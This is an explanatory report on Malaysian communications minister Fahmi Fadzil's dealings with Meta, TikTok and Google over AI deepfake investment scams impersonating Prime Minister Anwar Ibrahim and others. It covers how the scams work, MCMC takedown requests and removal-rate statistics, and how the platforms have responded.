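# Fahmi Fadzil on AI-generated deepfake scams and platform accountability in Malaysia

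## Who is Fahmi Fadzil, and how do the deepfake investment scams work?

Ahmad Fahmi bin Mohamed Fadzil, who goes by Fahmi Fadzil, is Malaysia's communications minister. Since 2023 he has argued that social media companies do too little to stop investment scams on their services. Many of these scams depend on deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. In Malaysia that person is often Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, who appears to recommend a scheme that promises enormous returns.

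Fahmi, a Kuala Lumpur native born in 1981, earned a degree in chemical engineering in the United States and worked as an actor and writer before joining Anwar's People's Justice Party in 2010. He has sat in parliament since 2018. He became minister of communications and digital in December 2022, shortly after Anwar formed his government. A reshuffle in December 2023 split the ministry in two. Gobind Singh Deo took the new digital ministry, and Fahmi kept communications. He is also the government's spokesperson. He still held the communications post on 26 November 2026, when The Star published *Jendela Phase 2 contractors must get MCMC nod before farming out work* (2026), which reported his remarks on a national broadband programme.

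The "MCMC" in that headline is the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the regulator through which Fahmi deals with the companies. It dates from 1998 and covers telecommunications, broadcasting, online activity and the post. It has its own chairman, Mohamad Salim Fateh Din, and answers to the communications minister. To get a video removed, the ministry usually instructs MCMC, which sends the platform (the social media or messaging service) a takedown request for that specific item. The ministry did this in January 2024 over fake television bulletins on Facebook, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Meta asked to take down fake videos of Bernama TV news bulletin*. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

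In May 2023, MCMC told the technology site SoyaCincau that it had limited power over platforms hosted abroad, according to Wong (2023), in *MCMC calls for intervention to punish platforms that allow scam ads*. It could still block an entire platform. Wong recalled that in 2017 MCMC blocked all of Steam, an online games shop, after Steam missed a 24-hour deadline to remove a single game, and lifted the block once Steam complied. Doing the same to Facebook would cut off millions of ordinary users. A licensing rule for the largest platforms, in force since 1 January 2025, gives MCMC more formal power over them.

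Teo Nie Ching has been Fahmi's deputy since 2022 and answers for the ministry in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of parliament. On 23 November 2026, she told MPs there to bring any evidence of AI manipulation involving Anwar's social media accounts to the House or to MCMC, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026). Several of the best-known government warnings about deepfakes of Anwar came from her, not Fahmi.

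### From a real recording to a bank transfer

Scammers often start with genuine footage. In June 2025, Lim Guan Eng, a former finance minister, recognised the source of one fake of himself as an interview he had given in English more than a decade earlier. In the fake, he spoke Mandarin. "They took an old clip, altered it to look new, and changed the language," he said, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. The AI imitates the speaker's voice and adjusts the mouth so that the lips fit the new words. The country's capital-market regulator described both techniques in Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Warns Public on Deepfake Investment Scams Impersonating Prominent Personalities* (2024).

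A smartphone and a 15-second audio clip are enough to make a convincing fake of an election candidate, the Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association said in The Star's *Election deepfakes now 'dangerously accessible', says cyber consumer group* (2026). The association was discussing politics, but scammers need the same materials, and any minister or tycoon has hours of recordings online.

Scammers post the video or pay a platform to show it as an advertisement, and copies then spread through messaging apps. The Securities Commission found that the postings usually carried a "Learn More" button or link to a sign-up page that collected personal details. Viewers were also prompted to download an application, which could expose them to other cybercrime. In The Star's *Rise in scams using deepfake videos* (January 2025), Teo described a different path, in which the video draws viewers into a WhatsApp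 group and the fraud develops there.

Once a viewer responds to the video, scammers contact them directly. Chan Kam, a former state assemblyman, tested one of these schemes in 2025 and described it in The Star's *Ex-rep turns the tables on deepfake scam ring* (2025). He clicked on an AI-generated video and left his contact details. Soon afterwards, someone phoned and invited him to invest US$250 (about RM1,100) for a promised return of RM5,000 to RM20,000. Chan sent the money, which he and several associates had pooled, to a bank account. The scammer then sent him daily updates on his supposed investment and urged him to add to it. Chan sent no more and wrote the money off.

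Victims who carry on can lose far more. On 6 March 2025 police described a 58-year-old insurance agent who had made 27 transfers to six company bank accounts in about two months, borrowing from banks, credit cards and friends. When she tried to withdraw the profits shown on her screen, the scammers demanded further payments. She lost about RM1.58 million, according to Media Selangor's *Insurance agent loses over RM1.5 mln to investment scam* (2025). She had met her contact on WhatsApp, and police did not say that a deepfake had drawn her in. But the later stages of her case look much like Chan's, with a small team persuading the victim by phone.

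A platform has the most control early in this sequence, when the video reaches viewers. In Chan's case, the rest happened over the telephone and through a bank. Any argument about what Meta or TikTok owes the victims has to start with how the video reached them, and it matters a great deal whether the platform hosted the video or sold advertising space for it.

### Why a paid ad differs from a post

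Users upload ordinary posts for free, and there are so many that the platform often learns a video is fraudulent only when an automated filter or a complaint flags it. The natural criticism of the company is then that it was slow to act.

When a platform takes money to show a scam ad, it has a chance to check the advertiser and the payment before anyone sees the video. It also shows the video to people who never followed the account behind it. The complaint is then that the platform accepted the ad at all, rather than that it was slow to remove it. Wong made this complaint against Meta in 2023. He argued that most scam ads would disappear if the company ran basic checks on new advertisers and set up a local moderation team, which he said it could afford given its significant advertising revenue from Malaysia. He gave no measurements to support "most". In January 2025, Teo made the point more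 mildly, saying platforms should monitor the paid content they promote because some of it may come from scammers.

The clearest evidence of how scammers pay to spread deepfakes comes from Britain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) traced a fake video of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, to a speech on energy he had given in Scotland the previous summer. Scammers had altered the footage with AI and run it on Facebook to promote a scheme called Quantum AI. The reporters counted 321 British ads for the scheme with a political or social label. People viewed these ads up to 1.2 million times, and the scammers paid between £15,000 and £31,000 for them, or roughly one to three pence a view. The reporters thought the true totals were probably much higher, because many of the ads lacked the label.

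At those prices, one such campaign probably earns Meta very little, so greed alone is a weak explanation for letting the ads through. A scammer probably also needs only a few victims to cover the bill. Meta told the Bureau that it had removed the offending ads and that it invested heavily in detection and trained reviewers. Google, which owns YouTube, said it had suspended advertiser accounts, and TikTok said it had removed the videos the reporters flagged. Yet new ads kept appearing after Meta blocked earlier ones. The scammers also seemed to have hijacked "verified" Facebook pages, some of them belonging to political organisations abroad. Advertiser verification, which checks who an advertiser is before its ads run, may therefore not solve the problem, since a check on the page's original owner would have found a real organisation.

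It is often hard to tell whether Malaysian officials are talking about paid ads or ordinary posts. The Securities Commission wrote of "postings", but "Learn More" is a standard button Meta offers advertisers, so at least some of those videos may have been ads. Free Malaysia Today named the two Facebook accounts that uploaded the fake television bulletins of January 2024 but did not say whether anyone had paid to promote the videos.

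### The Malaysian cases

The case involving Fahmi's own image is one of the least certain to have been a deepfake. On 5 May 2023 he posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote that it was false, that he had never promoted such an investment scheme and that he had reported it to MCMC. Wong described it as a scam ad that Meta had allowed and that misused Fahmi's image. A similar ad used the image of Mohd Shukri Ramli, the chief minister of Perlis, who went to the police. Neither Fahmi's post nor Wong's article mentions AI, and a scammer can put a minister's photograph beside a false quotation with any image editor. The episode shaped Fahmi's later approach to Meta. At about the same time, he instructed MCMC to find out why the company kept failing to deal with scam ads.

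The first public mention of AI on record came from Teo in January 2024. She said scammers had used it to make two videos in which presenters from Bernama TV, the national news agency's channel, appeared to read reports on dubious investment schemes. The channel's head lodged police reports. Teo said she had also seen an altered speech by the prime minister, Anwar, used the same way a few months earlier, in 2023. On 5 March 2024 she warned of another clip, in which Anwar appeared to discuss an investment with lucrative returns. This time she had sent the link straight to Meta, according to The Star's *Don't fall for scams using AI-edited videos of leaders, public told* (2024).

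By that July the Securities Commission had found deepfakes on Facebook and had them removed with Meta's help. Scammers were also impersonating more public figures. Teo said in January 2025 that the removed posts included fakes of the badminton player Lee Chong Wei and one showing Zeti Akhtar Aziz, a former central bank governor, giving investment tips in fluent Mandarin.

The police gave their fullest account in March 2025. Ramli Mohamed Yoosuf, who headed commercial crime investigations, said his officers had identified five AI-generated videos in circulation since the previous year. The most recent showed Anwar and Donald Trump. Others showed Elon Musk, the MP Teresa Kok and senior managers of Petronas, the state oil company. The videos invited the public to invest in schemes that supposedly had government backing and would pay up to 100 times the stake. Bernama's *Police Detect Five Deepfake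 Videos Linked to Investment Scam* (2025) reported that Ramli believed one syndicate had made all five. A few days earlier, he had said the video of Musk and Kok was a Facebook advertisement that promised earnings of up to RM100,000 a month for an initial RM1,200. This is one of the few Malaysian cases in which an official has said both that AI made the video and that it ran as an ad.

The same entry price appeared again in November 2025. Scammers had circulated deepfakes of Anwar and of the King, Sultan Ibrahim, and MCMC had them removed. New ones then appeared with the MP Yeo Bee Yin and the casino magnate Lim Kok Thay, promising a 200-fold return on RM1,200. All of this comes from Michael Chong, who runs the public complaints department of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, as reported in The Star's *Deepfake scam uses King and PM's faces to promote non-existent investment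 schemes* (2025). The shared price is weak evidence that the same people ran these scams, since scammers copy one another. The order of events is more informative because it shows that removing one set of videos did not stop the next.

The claim that AI made the 2024 and 2025 videos rests on statements by Teo, the police, the Securities Commission, Lim and Chong, none of whom described a technical test. In practice there is little reason to doubt them, because the prime minister did not record these pitches and someone must have faked his speech. However, ordinary editing and dubbing could account for the cruder clips, such as one Chong mentioned in which Anwar spoke English with a Tamil accent.

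The Malaysian cases reported in 2026 differ from the investment scams. In October, MCMC warned the public about AI-manipulated footage of the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, which had no apparent link to an investment scheme, according to The Star's *MCMC warns against misuse of AI to manipulate footage* (2026). Later that month, Chong described a fraud that sold the honorific title "Datuk". Astro Awani's *Waspada taktik penipuan guna AI jana gelaran 'Datuk'* reported that the fraud still used the prime minister's likeness to lend it authority, through manipulated images of people in ceremonial dress shaking hands with him in parliament.

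In May 2026, police in neighbouring Singapore released details of a scam that began with a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the secretary to the cabinet. The message invited the victim to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, but Wong and the other officials on the call were deepfakes, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to Beltran's *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (2026). Because the scammers used private messages and a private call, there was no advertiser for a platform to check and no public post for a regulator to report.

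## What has Fahmi demanded of Meta, TikTok and Google, and how have they answered?

Fahmi has directed most of his demands since December 2022 at Meta, particularly Facebook. They usually cover both scams and illegal online gambling, and often fake accounts or posts about race and religion. He has mentioned deepfakes specifically only a few times, most clearly in September 2025. Meta has mostly answered him in private meetings, so the public knows its promises to Malaysia mainly from his descriptions.

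### The legal threat of 2023

Fahmi addressed his first demand to his own regulator, MCMC. On 20 December 2022, within weeks of taking office, he wrote on Twitter that scam tactics on social media were "getting out of hand" and told MCMC that "we must take faster, tougher action". He was responding to an article about fake Facebook pages that posed as bookshops and offered free books on investing. The pages ran ads and moved anyone who responded into a WhatsApp chat, according to *Social Media scams getting out of hand* (Wong, 2022). The case did not involve deepfakes. Fahmi had a personal reason to care, as he had recently told a town hall meeting that a scam had cost his mother RM75,000 from her account at Tabung Haji, the pilgrimage savings fund. His tweet set no deadline and asked nothing of Meta directly.

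Scam ads were still rampant on Facebook the following May, when one of them used Fahmi's face. He instructed MCMC to find out from Meta why it was so slow to detect such ads, citing ones for cleaning services and car sales. He also said that platforms without a presence in Malaysia should set one up, since not having one could delay their response.

Meta already had an office in Kuala Lumpur, according to *Fahmi wants MCMC to find out why Meta fails to tackle scams* (Wong, 2023). The company had confirmed that an algorithm and a team outside Malaysia handled all its ad moderation, so nobody in the local office could take down an ad that a user reported. Some reported ads stayed up for days or weeks. A local office was therefore not much of a remedy. The local moderators Wong had called for would have been more useful, but Fahmi did not ask for them in his reported remarks.

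By 23 June MCMC, the regulator, had announced that it would take "definitive steps or legal action" against Meta for failing to cooperate, according to Wong (2023), in *Malaysia takes legal action against Meta for failing to tackle Facebook scams*. Its grounds were scam ads, impersonation, online gambling and content about race, royalty and religion. Fahmi did not make the threat himself. His comments around that time were about posts touching on race and religion, which he wanted to discuss with Meta. He also wanted to consider amending the communications law to give MCMC more authority, according to JURIST's *Malaysia to take legal actions against Meta* (2023). MCMC would not say what legal action it was considering.

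MCMC took no legal action. In July, Fahmi told Reuters that he did not think it needed to begin any "at this point in time", and he called Meta's cooperation "very positive". He said Meta had firmly committed to working with the regulator and the police, though the government was still considering fines for platforms that failed to tackle harmful content.

The threat may well have brought Meta into talks, but it is hard to tell what Malaysia gained from them. *Despite rising scams, Fahmi doesn't think MCMC's legal action is necessary* (Wong, 2023) describes a commitment with no target, no deadline and no change to how Meta checks advertisers. Earlier the same month, Fahmi had said that Malaysians lost nearly RM330 million to scams on Meta's services between January and May 2023, 25 per cent more than in all of 2022.

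### The complaints of 2025

In May 2025, at an event for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, Fahmi said Facebook had not done enough to remove scam and gambling ads "simply because scammers are paying for them", as Wong (2025) reported in *Facebook Scam Ads*. He offered no evidence about Meta's motives in those remarks, and he looked to the Online Safety Act, then awaiting royal assent, to change the company's behaviour. In June he ranked Facebook first for scam and gambling ads and TikTok second, Bernama reported. He also called Telegram, a messaging service, the weakest at managing scams and said "we need to be firm with these platforms".

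Fahmi made his main statement about deepfakes on 9 September 2025, during question time in the Dewan Negara, the upper house. Asked by Senator Rita Sarimah Patrick Insol about AI-related scams over the previous two years, he replied that social media platforms "are not taking online safety issues involving AI content seriously". His reasons, according to Bernama's *Some Socmed Platforms Ignore AI Fraud Takedown Directives* (2025), were that platforms had removed only about 84 per cent of the AI-based scam content that MCMC had reported to them that year, and that scammers had made deepfakes of the King and the prime minister to promote investment schemes.

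The deepfakes of the King and Anwar show that scammers can get such videos onto a platform, but not whether the company was indifferent or had tried and failed to stop them. Fahmi did not name the platforms he meant or ask for any immediate change in how they vet ads. He again pointed to the coming Act, which he said would require labels on AI-generated content and safety plans from each company.

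Less than two weeks later, Fahmi met Meta at MCMC's headquarters, along with senior officials from the police, the Attorney General's Chambers, the finance and home ministries and two national agencies for financial crime and cybersecurity. Afterwards he called Meta's efforts "deeply inadequate", according to The Vibes' *Facebook failing Malaysians on online crime* (2025), published on 22 September. He wanted Meta to remove unlawful content faster, and the government repeated its call for stricter identity and age checks linked to MyKad, the national identity card, and its digital counterpart. He said he would consider further action if Meta's cooperation did not improve. The Vibes reported, without quoting the company, that Meta had pledged to do better.

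The complaints that day ranged from gambling and scams to false information and drug-laced vape liquids. The Vibes' account does not mention deepfakes. The largest loss cited was from e-commerce scams on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which police data showed had cost Malaysians more than RM248 million between 2023 and August 2025, across 18,128 reported cases. These scams typically involve goods that never arrive, so the figure is not a good measure of what people lost to fake videos of Anwar.

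### The Reuters report on Meta's revenue

In early November 2025 Reuters reported, citing Meta's internal documents, that the company had projected it would earn about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or US$16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta disputed the estimate, calling it rough and too broad.

The report gave some support to the accusation Fahmi had made in May. One campaign may bring in little money, but the projected total was large enough to give Meta a financial reason to move slowly. That total covered every country and far more than deepfakes, so it does not show how much Meta earned from fake investment videos in Malaysia.

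MCMC responded on 8 November by ordering Meta to provide an official explanation and announcing an investigation. It said it shared Fahmi's concerns and that the allegations, if true, represented "a serious breach of public trust and a violation of Malaysian law". MCMC also said it had raised fraudulent ads with Meta before the Reuters report and had repeatedly advised the company to be more proactive, according to The Vibes' *Meta ordered to explain claims of profiting from scam and gambling ads* (2025). Neither Meta's explanation nor the result of the investigation appears to be public.

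A month later, with the Online Safety Act about to take effect, an MCMC official, Zurkarnain, set a stricter standard. He said the regulator expected platforms to comply with every takedown request and could penalise them if they did not. He conceded that the requests covered only reported content. "What has not been reported, nobody really knows, except the platform providers," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Online Safety Act needed to make platforms accountable for local laws* (2025).

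### Warnings and extensions in 2026

Fahmi raised deepfakes again on 21 February 2026, telling reporters that platforms could face substantial fines if they continued to allow "AI deepfakes, investment scams, and online gambling". He then said the government was giving them "a little time" to understand their duties, according to The Vibes' *Online fraud crackdown strengthens as ONSA enforcement begins* (2026).

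The next confrontation was mainly about fake accounts in the names of Malaysia's royal families. At a school event in Melaka on 9 May, Fahmi said he had summoned and reprimanded Meta over them. MCMC had identified more than 15,000 since January, using the names of 26 people. Fahmi was "very disappointed" in the team that managed Facebook, which he thought did not understand the constitutional standing of the Malay Rulers. Bernama's *Gov't To Take Action Against Meta Over Failure To Curb Fake Accounts* (2026) quotes him as saying that legal action was a last option, but "we are already close to that last option". His complaint also covered scam content that used the Rulers' names. He did not say how much of that content involved AI, and a fake account requires only a name and a photograph.

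Two days later, Fintech News Malaysia's *Meta Faces Government Action Over Online Scams and Fake Royal Family Accounts* (2026) reported that MCMC was reviewing measures to penalise Meta. The article relied on the Bernama story, so it is not separate evidence that the regulator had started a case.

On 24 May Fahmi spoke at the close of a government retreat on online scams in Kuala Lumpur. He said the government had in effect given Facebook a "last opportunity" to cooperate, according to Focus Gaming News' *Malaysian minister warns of possible action against Facebook over online gambling content*. The article added that any legal action would fall to MCMC. He also announced a proposal that asks more of the government's own agencies than of the platforms. It would create a special committee of regulators, police, banks and telecommunications companies, which he expected to be in place within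 two to three weeks of a cabinet paper. Part of the committee's job would be to spot new techniques sooner, including the misuse of AI, as Bernama reported in *91 Pct Of Social Media Contents Removed By MCMC* (2026).

In June, Fahmi told parliament that MCMC could issue written directives ordering platforms to obey the Act, though he was speaking mainly about age checks, according to Malaysiakini's *RM1m fine for social media platform operators failing to verify users' age* (2026).

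The platforms then got another extension instead of a penalty. On 5 August Fahmi said they were willing to follow two new codes under the Act but needed time to adjust their systems to remove scam and gambling content automatically. He wanted automation partly to save MCMC staff time. Malay Mail (2026) reported that he told the press conference each takedown request took them about 30 minutes. MCMC had made 470,593 requests for all kinds of harmful content by 17 August, so on his estimate they had taken roughly 235,000 working hours in under eight months.

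He said the goal was to automate the removal of content "that has been identified". If he meant content MCMC had already flagged, automation would help remove copies of known deepfakes but do much less against new ones.

In a speech on 18 August, Fahmi went further and demanded that platforms "detect, block and remove" harmful content on their own initiative. In many cases they acted only after MCMC or a member of the public complained, according to Malay Mail (2026). He was speaking in Putrajaya, the administrative capital, where MCMC and the Immigration Department were signing a cooperation agreement. He called Facebook the "most guilty" platform for online gambling and said it also enabled the most scams. He joked that there should be an annual award for the platform that committed the most sins against Malaysians. He also said he collected suspicious Facebook posts himself every morning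 after the dawn prayer and sent them to MCMC.

This is his most demanding request, because a company could remove every item MCMC reported and still fall short. It would also matter most for deepfake ads, which can reach thousands of people before anyone files a complaint. But the speech was largely about gambling. His only figure for Facebook's share, 78 per cent, was for gambling content, and Malay Mail's account does not mention deepfakes.

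Two days later, the columnist R. Nadeswaran argued in *Facebook hooked kids, paid extremists, but M'sia still waiting* (2026) that Malaysia already had enough laws to take on Meta and lacked only the will. Three years of threats are consistent with that view, and as far as public reporting shows, MCMC had neither fined nor sued Meta by early December 2026. In the government's defence, the Online Safety Act had been in force for less than a year, and the codes that spell out its duties were even newer.

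Fahmi has also had to defend MCMC against the opposite charge, that it removes too much. In a podcast interview reported on 24 September, he denied that the regulator was a political tool and said that platforms made the final decision on takedown requests. He said that even a complaint from him might not bring a post down (Akmal, 2026, *MCMC alat politik?*). This is hard to reconcile with MCMC's expectation that platforms will comply with every request. If a company risks a penalty each time it refuses, it is harder for Fahmi to say that the decision is the company's.

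On 3 December, Fahmi urged Malaysia to consider a law like Australia's that would let users set aside a platform's algorithm and choose what they see. He was concerned about false information and manipulation, according to Haizan (2026), in *Malaysia Perlu Pertimbang Undang-Undang Beri Pengguna Pilihan Ketepikan Algoritma Media Sosial*.

### What Meta has said and done

In February 2026, Meta published its fullest account of its work against deepfake ads, announcing lawsuits against advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam. The account does not mention Malaysia. One Brazilian group had used deepfakes of a prominent physician to sell unapproved health products. The Chinese defendant's scheme was more like the Malaysian scams, because it used images of celebrities to draw people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into supposed investment groups.

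Meta said that scam ads are designed to look real and are "not always easy to detect". It also described cloaking, in which a scammer shows Meta's review system a harmless web page and sends real users to a different one. Cloaking is a strong reason to doubt that a basic check before publication would stop most scam ads. Meta said it was using AI to detect cloaking. It had also sent legal warnings to eight former business partners over abusive services, which included renting out trusted accounts to help clients evade its controls.

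The measure most relevant to Anwar is a programme that protects the images of public figures whom scammers repeatedly impersonate. Meta said it covered more than 500,000 people worldwide but did not say whether Anwar was one of them. It would be useful for Fahmi to ask, and the question would be more specific than most of his demands.

Elsewhere in the region, Meta has publicised joint operations with police. In September 2026 it took action against 3.7 million scam-linked pages and accounts in a partnership with Singapore's police, and said it was moving from removing individual accounts to dismantling whole networks, according to CNA's *Meta takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026). In November it announced that it had removed 150,000 accounts in a crackdown with several forces, including Thailand's. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said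 then that the problem needed greater cooperation across the digital industry, according to Saiyasombut's *Scam sites stay active for years even after being blocked* (2026). These figures count accounts removed, not scams prevented, and Meta chose which ones to publicise. The operations do suggest that Meta will work closely with a government in the region when the target is criminal networks.

### TikTok and Google

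Little is on record about TikTok's or Google's dealings with Fahmi. TikTok was among the first to obtain a Malaysian licence, while Google and Meta were still operating without one in May 2025. Having a licence may have spared TikTok some criticism. When Fahmi complained about fake royal accounts in May 2026, he said some were on TikTok but most were on Facebook.

On 4 December 2026, Teo said MCMC had sent TikTok 103,149 takedown requests over scams by 15 November, against 85,203 for Facebook, which had led the year before (Haizan, 2026, *TikTok Atasi Facebook, MCMC Minta Padam Lebih 103,000 Kandungan Scam*). She concluded that TikTok had become the platform scammers used most, which *Scammer beralih ke TikTok, pintas Facebook sebagai rekod tertinggi* (Suradi, 2026) also reports. Less than four months earlier, Fahmi had said that Facebook enabled the most scams. Neither article reports a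 new demand of TikTok from Teo. She advised the public to distrust promises of very high returns and said MCMC would work more closely with the police.

Google has attracted even less attention, although MCMC said it had asked YouTube to remove 45,448 gambling ads in 2025, more than eleven times the number for TikTok. That figure came in the November 2025 statement that ordered Meta to explain itself. No public summons or threat of legal action against Google appears to have followed. The closest thing to a reply from either company on deepfake scams is what they told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism about the British ads in 2024.

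## What do the takedown figures he cites show?

Fahmi's main statistic on deepfakes is the 84 per cent he gave the upper house in September 2025. This removal rate, which he calls the compliance rate, is the number of items platforms removed divided by the number MCMC asked them to remove. He, Teo and their ministry have given many other counts, most with higher rates. None includes how long removals took.

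### Two counts that do not match

In August 2025 Fahmi told the lower house that MCMC had made 439 takedown requests over deepfake scams between 1 January and 15 August. Platforms had removed 417 of the items, or 95 per cent. Facebook accounted for 363 of the requests, TikTok for 59 and YouTube for 17, The Sun reported. On 9 September he told the upper house that, up to 31 August, MCMC had made 1,602 requests over "AI-based scam content" and platforms had removed 1,346, according to Bernama.

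If both counts covered the same thing, MCMC made 1,163 requests in 16 days, or about 73 a day, after averaging about two a day for the previous 227. It could have sent a large batch at once, for instance, but Fahmi mentioned no surge in either reported answer. The surge would also have had to end abruptly. At 73 a day, MCMC would have made about 3,300 more requests by 15 October, but Teo's total for deepfakes of every kind from January 2022 to that date was only 3,074, according to Bernama's *2,354 Deepfake, 46,966 Fake Content Taken Down Over Three Years Since 2022* (2025).

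Fahmi was more likely using two different categories. "AI-based scam content" could include videos that imitate no real person. In the August session he discussed an AI-made video of a nonexistent cable car, which had led an elderly couple to travel nearly 300 kilometres. MCMC could count a fraud like that as an AI scam but not as a deepfake scam.

MCMC does not appear to have published definitions that would settle this. The best clue is a written reply of 28 August 2025, reported in *More than 42,000 misleading AI-related postings removed since 2022* (Ruzman, 2025). In it, the ministry said platforms had removed 1,005 "deepfake investment scam postings" since 2022, and it listed 41,394 "false postings" separately. The headline adds the two together, although the ministry's label does not suggest that AI made all the false postings. The narrow investment category fits the August count much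 better than the September one. Unless removals surged, platforms could not have removed 1,346 items in eight months from a category that stood at 1,005 after three and a half years.

The September count may have included deepfakes that were not scams. In October, Teo said 2,354 deepfakes of all kinds had been removed since 2022, and she later put the 2024 figure at 817. Subtracting that figure and the 1,346 removals in the September count leaves 191 for 2022, 2023, the six weeks after August 2025 and any 2025 deepfakes outside the scam count. That is very few, given that MCMC had made 203 requests over deepfake bullying alone by mid-August. This is only an inference from totals that MCMC may have compiled in different ways, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

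### Deepfake counts up to November 2026

The removal rate for deepfakes rose after October 2025. In a written reply on 2 March 2026, Fahmi put the rate since 2022 at 92 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Over 5,400 fake image takedown requests from MCMC since 2022* (2026). Three days later, Teo put the rate since 2024 at 95 per cent, according to Bernama's *Deepfake Content Targeting Women A Concern, Nearly 7,000 Takedown Requests* (2026).

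In June she said platforms had removed more than 11,600 items after nearly 12,500 complaints about AI misuse, according to Bernama's *Over 11,600 Deepfake Content Taken Down Since 2024* (2026). Fahmi gave the latest total on 17 November, when he told the lower house that platforms had removed 13,883 deepfakes after complaints received since January 2024, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026).

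| Date given | Speaker | Period | Category | Requests | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Fahmi | 1 Jan–15 Aug 2025 | Deepfake scams | 439 | 417 | 95% |
| 28 Aug 2025 | Ministry | 1 Jan 2022–15 Aug 2025 | Deepfake investment scams | — | 1,005 | — |
| 9 Sep 2025 | Fahmi | 1 Jan–31 Aug 2025 | AI-based scams | 1,602 | 1,346 | 84% |
| 22 Oct 2025 | Teo | 1 Jan 2022–15 Oct 2025 | Deepfakes | 3,074 | 2,354 | 77% |
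| 2 Mar 2026 | Fahmi | 1 Jan 2022–15 Jan 2026 | Deepfakes and other manipulated images | 5,409 | 4,955 | 92% |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Teo | 1 Jan 2024–1 Mar 2026 | Deepfakes and other AI misuse | 6,987 | 6,657 | 95% |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Teo | 2024–15 Jun 2026 | False or deepfake content | Nearly 12,500 (complaints) | Over 11,600 | About 93% |
| Oct 2026 | Ministry | 1 Jan 2025–15 Sep 2026 | Deepfakes of party leaders | — | 713 | — |
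| 17 Nov 2026 | Fahmi | 1 Jan 2024–31 Oct 2026 | Deepfakes and other manipulated images | — | 13,883 | — |

The 2026 totals are not counts of investment scams. Teo gave her March figures at an International Women's Day event, while discussing inappropriate content that targets women. Astro Awani's *713 kandungan deepfake libat pemimpin politik diturunkan* cites a ministry reply that counted 713 deepfakes of party leaders, roughly 5 per cent of the deepfakes removed over a similar period. Some of the 713 may have been political smears rather than scams.

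The totals also don't reliably show whether the problem is growing. If Teo and Fahmi were counting the same thing, platforms removed about 45 deepfakes a day between January and mid-June 2026 and about 17 a day from then until the end of October. The drop could mean that scammers posted fewer, that platforms caught more without being asked, or that the public complained less.

### Scams and other content

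Most of the wider figures cover scams in general. Teo's category includes fake accounts and impersonation, according to The Star's *MCMC takedown requests for harmful online content surge, driven by AI abuse* (2026). It also includes deepfakes, according to TechNave's *Teo Nie Ching* (2025), so adding the deepfake and scam counts together would count some items twice.

About 1 per cent of MCMC's scam takedown requests to Facebook concerned deepfakes. MCMC had sent Facebook 363 requests over deepfake scams by mid-August 2025. The Vibes reported that MCMC had sent the platform 37,722 requests over scams of all kinds by 19 September.

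| Date given | Speaker | Period | Category | Requests | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (apparently) | Fahmi | Year to date | All harmful content | 174,473 | 159,518 | 91% |
| Sep 2025 | Fahmi | To 19 Sep 2025 | Facebook, all content | 168,774 | — | — |
| Sep 2025 | Fahmi | To 19 Sep 2025 | Facebook, gambling | 120,127 | 114,665 | 95% |
| Sep 2025 | Fahmi | To 19 Sep 2025 | Facebook, scams | 37,722 | 36,918 | 98% |
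| 14 Oct 2025 | Fahmi | 1 Jan 2022–30 Sep 2025 | Scams | Nearly 140,000 | 133,348 | 95% |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Fahmi | 1 Jan 2022–30 Sep 2025 | Cyberbullying | 50,160 | 38,470 | 77% |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Fahmi | 1 Jan 2022–1 Mar 2026 | Pornography | 6,481 | 5,203 | 80% |
| 22 Aug 2026 | Teo | 2025 | Scams | 102,113 | 98,503 | 96% |
| 22 Aug 2026 | Teo | 1 Jan–15 Jul 2026 | Scams | 106,268 | 99,693 | 94% |
| 24 Sep 2026 | Fahmi | Not stated | All requests | — | — | 87–92% (estimate) |
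| 28 Oct 2026 | Teo | To 15 Oct 2026 | Scams | — | 170,633 | — |

Platforms remove scams more readily than most other content MCMC reports. The removal rate for scams in the table never falls below 94 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for cyberbullying in Bernama's *Over 130,000 Scam-related Content Items Removed As Of Sept 30* (2025) and 80 per cent for pornography in Bernama's *80 Pct of 6,481 Pornographic Content Removed Following MCMC Requests* (2026). Whether a post is bullying is often a matter of opinion, while few people would defend a fake investment scheme. Fahmi's September 2025 figure of 84 per cent is therefore oddly low for a scam count, which is another reason to suspect that it included other kinds of AI content.

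Facebook's 98 per cent takedown rate is hard to reconcile with the "deeply inadequate" effort Fahmi described that same day. He complained that the remaining posts were still in circulation, but only 804 of them were scams, against 5,462 for gambling. The number of requests supports his criticism better, because MCMC or a member of the public had to find nearly 38,000 scam posts that Facebook had missed or left up. But it is hard to judge how badly Facebook did without knowing how many Malaysian scam posts it removed unprompted.

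Fahmi's estimate of 87 to 92 per cent, which Akmal reported in September 2026, came from a podcast interview and had no stated period. Its two ends match the rates he gave parliament that March, 87 per cent for false content and 92 per cent for deepfakes, so he may have been recalling those.

Teo gave no start date for the 170,633 scam removals reported in Astro Awani's *MCMC turunkan 170,633 kandungan dalam talian berkaitan penipuan*, but they almost certainly cover 2026 alone. Platforms had removed 99,693 scam items by 15 July, according to Bernama's *Nearly 100,000 Scam-related Content Removed As Of July* (2026). A count that also included the 98,503 removals from 2025 would have passed 198,000 by then.

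### Do any of the figures show that platforms are slow?

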